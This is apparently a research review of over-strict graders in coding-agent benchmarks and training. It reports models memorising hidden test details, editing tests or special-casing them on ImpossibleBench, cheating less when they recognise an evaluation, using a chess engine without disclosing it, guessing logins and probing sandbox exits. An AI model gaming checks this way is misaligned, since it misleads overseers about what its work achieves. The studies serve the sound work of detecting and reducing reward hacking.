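OpenAI first suspected a problem with SWE-bench Verified when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, `django-14725`, the hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for this parameter, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named parameter would fail.

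GPT-5.2 apparently remembered the `edit_only` parameter from the developers' solution and expected the tests to look for it. In its written reasoning, it described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1. The model worked out that its copy of the code might predate the change, decided to add the parameter, and noted that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

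An over-strict test gives an advantage to models with this kind of memory. Suppose two models are equally good at repairing Django, but only one was trained on the release notes. A test of the program's behaviour would score them equally, but a test that requires `edit_only` would favour the model that recalls the notes. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems in their training data, because they have information that the task leaves out. In reinforcement learning, such recall would also earn a reward, as may have happened with the pandas warning that had to match the developers' exact sentence.

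To test how much the models had memorised, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that one patch had deleted, and Gemini reproduced details of another task from little more than its ID.

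These probes show that the models remembered some solutions, but not that memory explains all 31 passes. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of those tasks. On others, the model may have guessed a name that fitted the maintainers' usual conventions, and the patch would be the same whether it guessed the name or remembered it. Tasks written after a model's training data ends would help separate the two, because the model couldn't have seen their solutions. OpenAI also doesn't say how many near-impossible tasks GPT-5.2 failed, so its success rate on them is unknown.

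### Tests that contradict the instruction

A model that can't recall or guess a requirement may still pass by getting around the grader. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this on tasks that they should not be able to pass honestly.

ImpossibleBench uses repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected result, so that `f(2) == 4` becomes `f(2) == 5`. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds the altered one. For the repair tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the reference patch or an empty patch passed. The benchmark has 349 repair tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions.

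The agents could read and edit the tests, unlike a policy facing hidden tests. They could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The prompt included instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents changed the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

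Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. That is reasonable for the conflicting tasks, because no ordinary program can satisfy two contradictory checks, but it is less certain for the one-off tasks. OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench Verified tests that enforce details the issue never mentions. If Claude Sonnet 4 altered one of those details, such as the wording of an error message, the reference patch would fail, but a patch with the new wording wouldn't contradict the issue. The altered test would be over-strict rather than broken, and the agent could learn the requirement by reading the test and then meet it. This might explain part of the gap between GPT-5's pass rates of 76% on the one-off tasks and 54% on the conflicting tasks.

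Prompt wording also made a large difference. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone but didn't say what to do about a faulty test. With the strictest prompt, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The effect was smaller on the repair tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

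Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents end an attempt by reporting that the task was faulty. On the conflicting repair tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the original benchmark. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on the agents having no accepted way to give up.

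This option would help less with a hidden over-strict grader, because a model can report only the faults it can detect. In the archive task described earlier, GPT-5.4 could have pointed out that the instruction gave no key names, but it could not have inferred that the tests would look up `archived_successfully`.

Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to almost zero, but also lowered scores on the original benchmark. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions the models had broadened to accommodate unexpected tests. Of the conditions in the study, this one most resembles a hidden over-strict grader.

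### What developers report

Anthropic (2025) included a set of impossible coding tasks in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and later corrected wrong numbers in the results. The card's section on reward hacking, quoted in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), describes special-casing as writing "insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests. According to the card, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended towards this kind of behaviour.

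Later models did better but still cheated often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates on impossible tasks, in percent:

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 3.8 |

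Mythos Preview cheated on one in five coding tasks even with a prompt against cheating. On computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with this kind of prompt than without it. These tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so comparing the rates can't show a trend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also describes a classifier that flagged training episodes in which the model sought answers, reference solutions or hidden tests that the task hadn't supplied. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The classifier flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models in the comparison.

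Those percentages cover ordinary training tasks, many of which an honest solution can presumably pass, so they aren't comparable with the rates on impossible tasks. Anthropic also cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on context. It lists impossible tasks as a possible blind spot in its automated audit of the model's behaviour. When a task can't be completed inside the sandbox (the sealed environment where the model works), models sometimes look for a way out of it.

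Independent tests from late 2026 suggest that the newest models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that reached this conclusion about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In peralice's tests, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. These tasks offered a tempting shortcut, but it may have been possible to complete them honestly.

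Fable 5.2 may also behave better when it recognizes a test. In one environment, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if the pattern holds, a model that rarely cheats on obviously impossible tasks may cheat more often on an ordinary-looking task with an over-strict grader.

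### Cheating or a different interpretation

An unclear instruction can also lead to behaviour that looks like cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6-astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess program available in its environment. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts.

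The sample is small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. It doesn't prove that the original behaviour was an honest misunderstanding, because the definition may also have acted as a warning. The model also never disclosed in its final output that it had used the program, which makes that explanation less convincing. Still, counting cheating only under the first prompt would not have shown how much the model's behaviour depended on one undefined phrase.

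In another case, the grader failed a model for a useful solution. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task in which a customer wanted to change a basic-economy booking, which the airline didn't allow. The benchmark's expected answer was therefore a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the customer could upgrade to another cabin first and then change the flights.

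Anthropic called this solution legitimate and said the benchmark had marked it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company added that finding ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When Anthropic stated explicitly in the policy that no route to a change was allowed, the model stopped using the workaround. So the grader was over-strict in failing this behaviour if the airline meant to forbid only direct changes, and fair if it meant to forbid every route to a change.

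### Signs of a changed style

A policy trained on many over-strict graders might learn to guess common file names or try to satisfy several possible requirements at once. In the invented CSV task, it could save the report as both `/app/report.csv` and `/app/output/report.csv`. This would pass the strict path check, but the rewritten grader would reject the submission because the instruction specifies one file.

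Hedging works for some requirements but not others. A JSON report can contain both `archived_successfully` and `successfully_archived`, but its status can't be both `ok` and `success`. Where hedging works, users may get cluttered output, which would not lower an ordinary accuracy score.

Few studies have measured these habits directly. The experiment in which a policy stopped answering in English measured a change in style, but its grader was artificial. The broadened solutions in ImpossibleBench look more like hedging on realistic tasks. However, Zhong and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, without a count, and didn't compare the models before and after training on synthetic environments.

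The closest evidence from a real training run comes from Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1. Some of its computer-use tasks began at a login screen, but the prompt didn't provide the login details, so training rewarded attempts that guessed them or found another way past the screen. As with an unstated file name, the policy needed the details to pass but couldn't infer them from the prompt.

Anthropic then tested its models in containers that hadn't shown this problem during training. Every model tried to guess login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in around 20% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread beyond the faulty tasks. It audited all its computer-use environments, found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an opportunity for it, and temporarily removed those from future training.

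This behaviour was measured, but its cause is less certain. Every model Anthropic tested tried to guess, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks, so the result can't show how much those tasks contributed. The graders in those tasks also differed from over-strict ones. They rewarded something the model shouldn't have done, whereas an over-strict grader might reward a harmless choice such as a folder name.

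Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It did so in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant throughout, which doesn't suggest that this stage of training strengthened the habit. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the episodes, and Anthropic doesn't think that most of the flagged ones involved exploiting the grader. A model that reasons about what hidden tests will check may be more likely to hedge, but this measurement doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 did.

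### What could have caused the behaviour

A model's behaviour on an impossible task doesn't show that training on over-strict graders caused that behaviour. Cheating earns reward when a grader wrongly accepts it, and a grader that rejects every rollout gives no reward.

An over-strict grader could, however, make successful cheating more rewarding. Suppose a group contains five correct solutions, two wrong ones, and one that passes by cheating. If the grader also accepts the correct solutions, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +0.58. If it rejects them all, the cheating rollout gets +2.65 and the correct solutions get −0.38.

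None of the observations of finished models can isolate this effect, because a model could learn the same shortcuts from lenient graders alone or from human-written code that contains them. The ImpossibleBench results also show that the prompt and the option to report a fault can change a model's behaviour without further training.

A low cheating rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic has added training tasks that discourage hacking. A model could learn from these tasks to stop when it sees contradictory tests, but still prefer the file names, formats and code structure that over-strict graders had rewarded.

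## Trials of methods for making strict graders fairer

Over-strict checks are usually easy to fix once someone has found them. Developers can loosen the test, add the missing requirement to the instruction or drop the task. Finding the checks is harder, and most of the methods developers have tried are for finding them. Few of the trials count how many correct solutions a grader rejects before and after the change.

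### Running the reference solution

The pipeline of Chu and colleagues runs three kinds of checks on every new test suite. The reference solution must pass every test, and an empty attempt must fail them all. Each incomplete version, made by removing steps from the reference solution, must fail at least one test. An agent repairs the suite until it meets these conditions or the budget runs out. Of 5,035 tasks with a working container, 1,530 passed.

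Chu and colleagues say that the first trial prevents false negatives, "where overly rigid tests reject correct solutions". It prevents them only for the one correct solution to which the agent has already fitted the tests. It therefore catches broken graders, but the strict grader for the invented CSV task would pass all three kinds of trial. In the replay by Li and colleagues, about a quarter of the suites that passed a similar check rejected another correct solution.

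The trial with incomplete solutions can make a grader stricter. The reference solution for the CSV task sorts people from oldest to youngest, which the instruction doesn't require. If the pipeline removes the sorting step, the shortened program still writes a correct report, but the trial requires at least one test to reject it. The easiest way to meet that requirement is to add a test for the order. That would be fair only if the agent also added the order to the instruction, which this pipeline allows.

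Four of the researchers also checked by hand whether the instruction stated every constraint in the tests for a subset of 200 tasks. This is a direct check for over-strictness, but it depends on the researchers noticing each unstated constraint.

Some pipelines have no reference solution to run. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system that generates an instruction, input files and tests, but no solution. They consider it too difficult to produce correct solutions without people to verify them, so they aim for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Leaving out the solution removes one possible cause of overfitting, although the models that Yin and colleagues studied wrote strict graders without seeing a solution. Without a solution, nobody can confirm that a task is solvable before training on it.

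One of their experiments hints at the cost. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's attempts at the generated tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Attempts kept | Number | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4 |
| Only those the agent completed | 104,603 | 6.7 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1 |

Pi and colleagues attribute the drop to losing data and useful examples of agents recovering from errors. Bad graders could also have contributed by rejecting correct attempts, but the experiment can't show whether they did. The last two rows are the closest in size, and their scores differ by less than the margin of error. Selecting attempts by test results therefore gave no detectable advantage over selecting attempts the agent had finished.

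### Stating the requirement

A test that opens one fixed path is no longer over-strict if the instruction gives that path. Peng and colleagues take this approach. Chu and colleagues do too, and they also tell the model to leave out arbitrary details of the original recording, such as custom labels and printed banners.

In the CSV task, adding "save the report as `/app/output/report.csv`, oldest person first" to the instruction would make two of the four strict checks fair. The instruction could also require a newline at the end of the file, though few people would think to ask for one. Requiring a function called `users_over` is harder to justify, because it gives away part of the program's design and the person who wanted the report has no use for the function.

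The best evidence that this method works is that the SWE-Bench Pro instructions repaired by Dan and colleagues let agents solve tasks they had all failed before.

The evidence from Peng and colleagues is weaker. They took two attempts at each of 602 generated tasks and trained a small model to prefer whichever attempt passed more tests. The model's score rose from 4.8% to 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal-Bench Pro, but fell from 14.7% to 14.4% on Terminal-Bench 1.0. These changes are small, and the 4.8% score had a margin of about 1.8 points either way, though Peng and colleagues conclude that the tests give a trustworthy signal. They also did not compare these tasks with ones that left the paths unstated, so the trial can't show what stating them achieved.

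The drawback is that the task prescribes details people rarely supply when asking for help, such as absolute paths, JSON keys and the number of decimal places. A policy trained only on instructions this detailed may become good at following specifications but get little practice at choosing sensible defaults. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

SessionFarmer, the system that Lu, Zeng and colleagues built to turn coding sessions into tasks, uses a separate model to check that each task's instruction doesn't reveal the reference patch's implementation choices. The tests therefore have to accept solutions that make different choices.

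### Trying a different solution

The easiest way to look for other valid solutions is to imagine them. Peng and colleagues instruct the agent that writes the tests to follow four steps for each check. It first drafts the check. It then imagines a lazy agent that submits an empty file or made-up data, and if that would pass, the check is too weak. Next it imagines an expert who solves the task in a different way. The check is too strict if the expert's work would fail. Finally, the agent writes the final version.

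This procedure never runs a second solution. The pipeline's automatic check at the end of each stage only confirms that the expected files exist. The model that imagines the expert also wrote the check, so it may make the same mistaken assumption twice, as Yin and colleagues found when models tested graders on their own sample solutions.

SessionFarmer runs a second solution. Lu, Zeng and colleagues describe a loop that works like this:

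1. One agent writes the instruction and up to five broken versions of the reference patch, each of which violates a single requirement.
2. A second agent writes the tests. It can see the reference patch but not the broken versions.
3. The tests have to pass the reference patch in three separate runs, fail the starting code and catch every broken version. If a broken version gets through, the second agent learns which requirement it violates and how it misbehaves, but never sees its code.
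4. A blind solver attempts the task with only the instruction, the starting code and the container.
5. The second agent reads the solver's patch, decides whether it meets the instruction, and compares that judgement with the tests' verdict.
6. If the two disagree, the agent revises the tests up to six times. The new tests have to agree with its judgement and still satisfy step 3, or the pipeline drops the task.

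The broken versions in step 3 expose lenient tests. In one task, a server has a list of permitted network addresses and should admit everyone if the list is empty. A broken version also admitted everyone if the list contained only address ranges. The first tests missed this because every list they used mixed ranges with single addresses, so the agent added a test with a list of only ranges. The first valid test suites missed 271 of 1,307 broken versions, or 21%.

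The blind solver can expose errors in either direction, but it reveals an overly strict check only if its patch is correct and differs from the reference patch in the relevant way. In the CSV task, a solver that wrote no `users_over` function would reveal the faulty import. If that solver also happened to list the oldest person first, the agent would have no reason to remove the check on order.

SessionFarmer uses one blind attempt per task. Suppose the solver succeeds with probability $s$ and the grader rejects a share $f$ of correct solutions. If the review is always right, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts exposes the fault is

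$$1 - (1 - sf)^k$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, one attempt exposes the fault 10% of the time, and ten independent attempts expose it 65% of the time. Real attempts by one model would expose it less often, because they tend to resemble each other. In SessionFarmer, the solver and the test writer are both GPT-5.6-sol, so the solver may make the same assumption that made the test too strict. The reviewer has also seen the reference patch and is judging its own tests.

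### What the loop changed

To measure the effect, Lu, Zeng and colleagues ran the same patches against the first draft and the final version of each test suite for 30 tasks whose tests the loop had revised. The percentages are theirs, and the counts and $J$ (the pass rate of correct work minus the pass rate of wrong work) are calculated from them.

| Patches by | Tests | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | $J$ |
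|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | First draft | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Final | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | First draft | 38 of 47 (80.9%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | Final | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 0.21 |

For GPT-5.6-terra, the final tests accepted 17 more correct patches and 6 more wrong ones, which reduced total errors from 37 to 26. For GPT-5.5, they accepted 15 more correct patches and 7 more wrong ones, which reduced total errors from 43 to 35. The improvement also held for models other than the blind solver, including the older GPT-5.5. The final tests still rejected between a third and a half of the correct patches.

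Some of the improvement came from repairing broken graders rather than loosening strict ones, since nine of the 30 first drafts had failed basic checks such as passing the reference patch. These repairs may also explain some of the increase in false positives, because a grader that rejects everything never accepts a wrong patch, and almost any repair will make it accept a few. The experiment doesn't distinguish repaired graders from loosened ones, or measure the broken versions and the blind solver separately. The labels came from GPT-6-astra and have the problems described earlier.

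$J$ is only a rough summary here, because it pools 30 test suites and treats their errors as random.

On these 30 tasks, the loop used an average of 9 million tokens and 65 minutes of working time per task, compared with 1.4 million tokens and 18 minutes for a single draft. Lu, Zeng and colleagues put the whole construction process at about 106 minutes per finished task. They contrast this with FrontierCode, a human-written benchmark that reportedly took over 40 hours of maintainers' effort per task.

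### Strictness against leniency

Whether the exchange in this trial was a good one depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. Suppose the developer keeps only the passing patches and trains another model to imitate them. With the first drafts, 16 of the 19 passing GPT-5.6-terra patches were correct, or 84%. With the final tests, 33 of 42 were correct, or 79%. The developer gets twice as many good examples in a slightly dirtier collection. (For GPT-5.5 the share of good examples rose slightly, from 64% to 67%.)

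A weaker policy would make the dirt more noticeable. Imagine 100 attempts of which only 10 are correct, and apply the error rates measured for GPT-5.6-terra:

| Tests | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3.2 | 7.3 | 30% |
| Final | 6.6 | 21.9 | 23% |

The final tests have the higher $J$, but more than three-quarters of the patches they pass are wrong. The larger gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong patches should speed up reinforcement learning if the errors are random. If the wrong patches pass because of a flaw that a policy can learn to exploit, the looser tests could do more harm than the strict ones, as inserted false positives did in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. No one appears to have trained a policy on both versions of SessionFarmer's tests to see which effect is larger.

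Changing a grader can reduce both false rejections and false acceptances. Deleting a check from the CSV grader makes it more lenient, but the rewritten version accepts all four correct alternatives and rejects the hardcoded script that the original passed. Making a given check stricter or looser trades one error for the other, but a developer can sometimes avoid this trade-off by checking something else.

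### Deleting tests that known-correct programs fail

Thousands of human solutions to programming contest problems already exist, so a developer can run a new test on many of them and delete the test if they fail it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this approach to rebuild the tests for a contest dataset from DeepMind. *CodeContests+* had reported that the old tests rejected nearly all correct submissions for more than 4,000 problems.

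A language model writes small programs that generate test inputs, 15 at a time, but it never writes the expected outputs. The system confirms that up to ten human solutions pass the original tests, then runs them on the new inputs. It keeps a set of inputs only if at least two solutions print identical output for all 15, and that output becomes the expected answer. A later stage requires stronger agreement and can remove individual tests, human solutions or whole problems.

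This catches a common kind of strict test. In the earlier problem of finding two positive integers that add up to 10, two contestants might print `1 9`. That would become the expected answer, and everyone who printed `4 6` would fail. So many failures would show that something is wrong with the test.

But widespread failure can also mean that the test has found a mistake that most of the programs share. A common way to check whether a number is a perfect square in Python is to ask whether its square root is a whole number:

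```python
math.sqrt(n).is_integer()
```

This check works for small numbers, but it wrongly returns `True` for 9,999,999,999,999,999, which is one less than the square of 100,000,000, because Python rounds the number up before taking the root. If the original tests used only small numbers, every program with this line would count as known-correct. Most of them would then fail a new test with the large number, and deleting that test would leave the bug undetected. Because the expected answers come from agreement between programs, the shared mistake could even become the expected answer, and the test would then reject correct programs.

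Someone has to check why the programs disagree. In the first example, they print different answers that all satisfy the problem. In the second, an exact method such as Python's `math.isqrt` shows that most of them are wrong. Chambon and colleagues note that a new failure can mean an invalid test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem. They accept losing some usable data to get cleaner labels.

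They also remove ambiguous problems instead of writing special checkers for them. This avoids wrong verdicts but biases the collection toward problems with one right answer. It could exclude many problems, because a quarter of those in HARDTESTS needed a custom function to compare answers.

The training results are weak evidence on whether the new tests are fairer. Three models trained with the additional correctness tests scored between 1.1 and 2.0 points lower on LiveCodeBench than the same models trained with the original tests. Those differences are within the likely noise, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding tests from that of filtering them. The method is also hard to apply to newly generated terminal tasks, which lack a supply of human solutions.

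### Checking properties instead of exact outputs

When a task has many right answers, the grader can check the properties that every right answer must have. Suppose the task is to assign conference talks to rooms and hours without any clashes. Comparing the timetable with a reference timetable would reject almost every valid answer. This function would not:

```python
def is_valid(timetable, talks):
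    booked = sorted(talk for talk, room, hour in timetable)
    slots = {(room, hour) for talk, room, hour in timetable}
    return booked == sorted(talks) and len(slots) == len(timetable)
```

The grader requires each talk to appear once and no two talks to share a room and an hour. It would accept a timetable that puts every talk in a nonexistent room, which is a false positive, because it doesn't check that the rooms exist. Requiring an unnecessary property produces false negatives instead.

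Chu and colleagues' tests check the final state of the container instead of the commands that produced it. To see how differently agents worked, the researchers compared the commands in each successful attempt with those in the reference solution. The median overlap, the number of shared commands divided by the number that appeared in either, was 21.4%. In one task, the reference solution used a tool called ettercap to extract login details from recorded network traffic. Agents used tshark and Python instead, and the tests accepted their work.

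This is good evidence that the tests don't require agents to copy the reference solution's commands, but the comparison covers only attempts that passed, so it can't show how many correct attempts the tests rejected. Agents can also use different commands and still write identical files. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution. Chu and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to find the right tool, but some of the tests might instead have depended on that tool's particular output.

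### Training a model to write fairer tests

All of these methods apply to tests a model has already written. Lu and colleagues instead tried to improve the model that writes the tests, using the same kind of scores as in their SWEPATCHTEST benchmark.

They collected test-writing sessions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 20,000 code-repair tasks, none from a project in the benchmark. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate a selection of these sessions. One selection favoured test suites that failed the buggy code and passed the reference patch. Another favoured suites that accepted many correct patches and rejected many wrong ones. Each contained 2 billion tokens, added to the same basic training in code repair. A final version used 4 billion tokens chosen by the patch scores. The table gives the results on the benchmark, in percent:

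| Test-writing sessions added | Right on buggy code and reference patch | Wrong patches detected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.89 | 20.75 | 25.28 |
| 2 billion tokens, chosen by reference patch | 39.26 | 59.00 | 43.98 |
| 2 billion tokens, chosen by many patches | 40.39 | 64.37 | 50.27 |
| 4 billion tokens, chosen by many patches | 41.20 | 72.14 | 51.62 |

With the same amount of data, choosing sessions by their verdicts on many patches raised acceptance by 6.3 points and detection by 5.4. Doubling the data then raised detection by almost 8 points but acceptance by little more than 1, so the extra data did little to make the tests fairer.

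Part of the gain may come from tests running more reliably, since fixing crashes and timeouts would raise both scores without making any check less strict. But those fixes should also have raised the score for the buggy code and reference patch, which rose by only 1.1 points.

Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the two selections was statistically significant. Their strictest measure requires the right verdict on every patch for a task, and the models met it on about 14 and 20 of the 619 tasks.

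The method needs pools of patches for the training tasks that someone has labelled correct or wrong. If the labels come from over-strict official tests, the selection will favour new tests that are strict in the same way. The trial also measures only the quality of the tests. It doesn't train a policy by reinforcement learning on graders that the improved model wrote.

### Reviewing rejected work

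A developer can also keep the tests unchanged and have a model reconsider the submissions that fail. TinyV did this for maths answers during training, but nobody appears to have published an equivalent trial for agent tasks.

In SessionFarmer, the first-draft tests rejected 68 patches by GPT-5.6-terra, 34 of which were correct. Revising the tests let through 17 more correct patches and 6 more wrong ones. To do better than the revision on both counts, such a reviewer would have to accept more than 17 of the correct patches and fewer than 6 of the wrong ones. A capable model might manage that, but the models that Jin and Chen tested often called correct code wrong, and a reviewer that did the same would still reject most of the correct patches.

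A reviewer that decides rewards during training gives the policy something new to exploit. SessionFarmer's reviewer finishes before training begins, so the policy cannot influence it, but the reviewer also never sees the solutions the policy produces later. A developer could sample rejected rollouts during training, have a model flag the suspicious ones, and have a person confirm the fault before anyone changes the test. That would keep the model's judgment out of the reward, but the policy would keep learning from the faulty test until someone fixed it.
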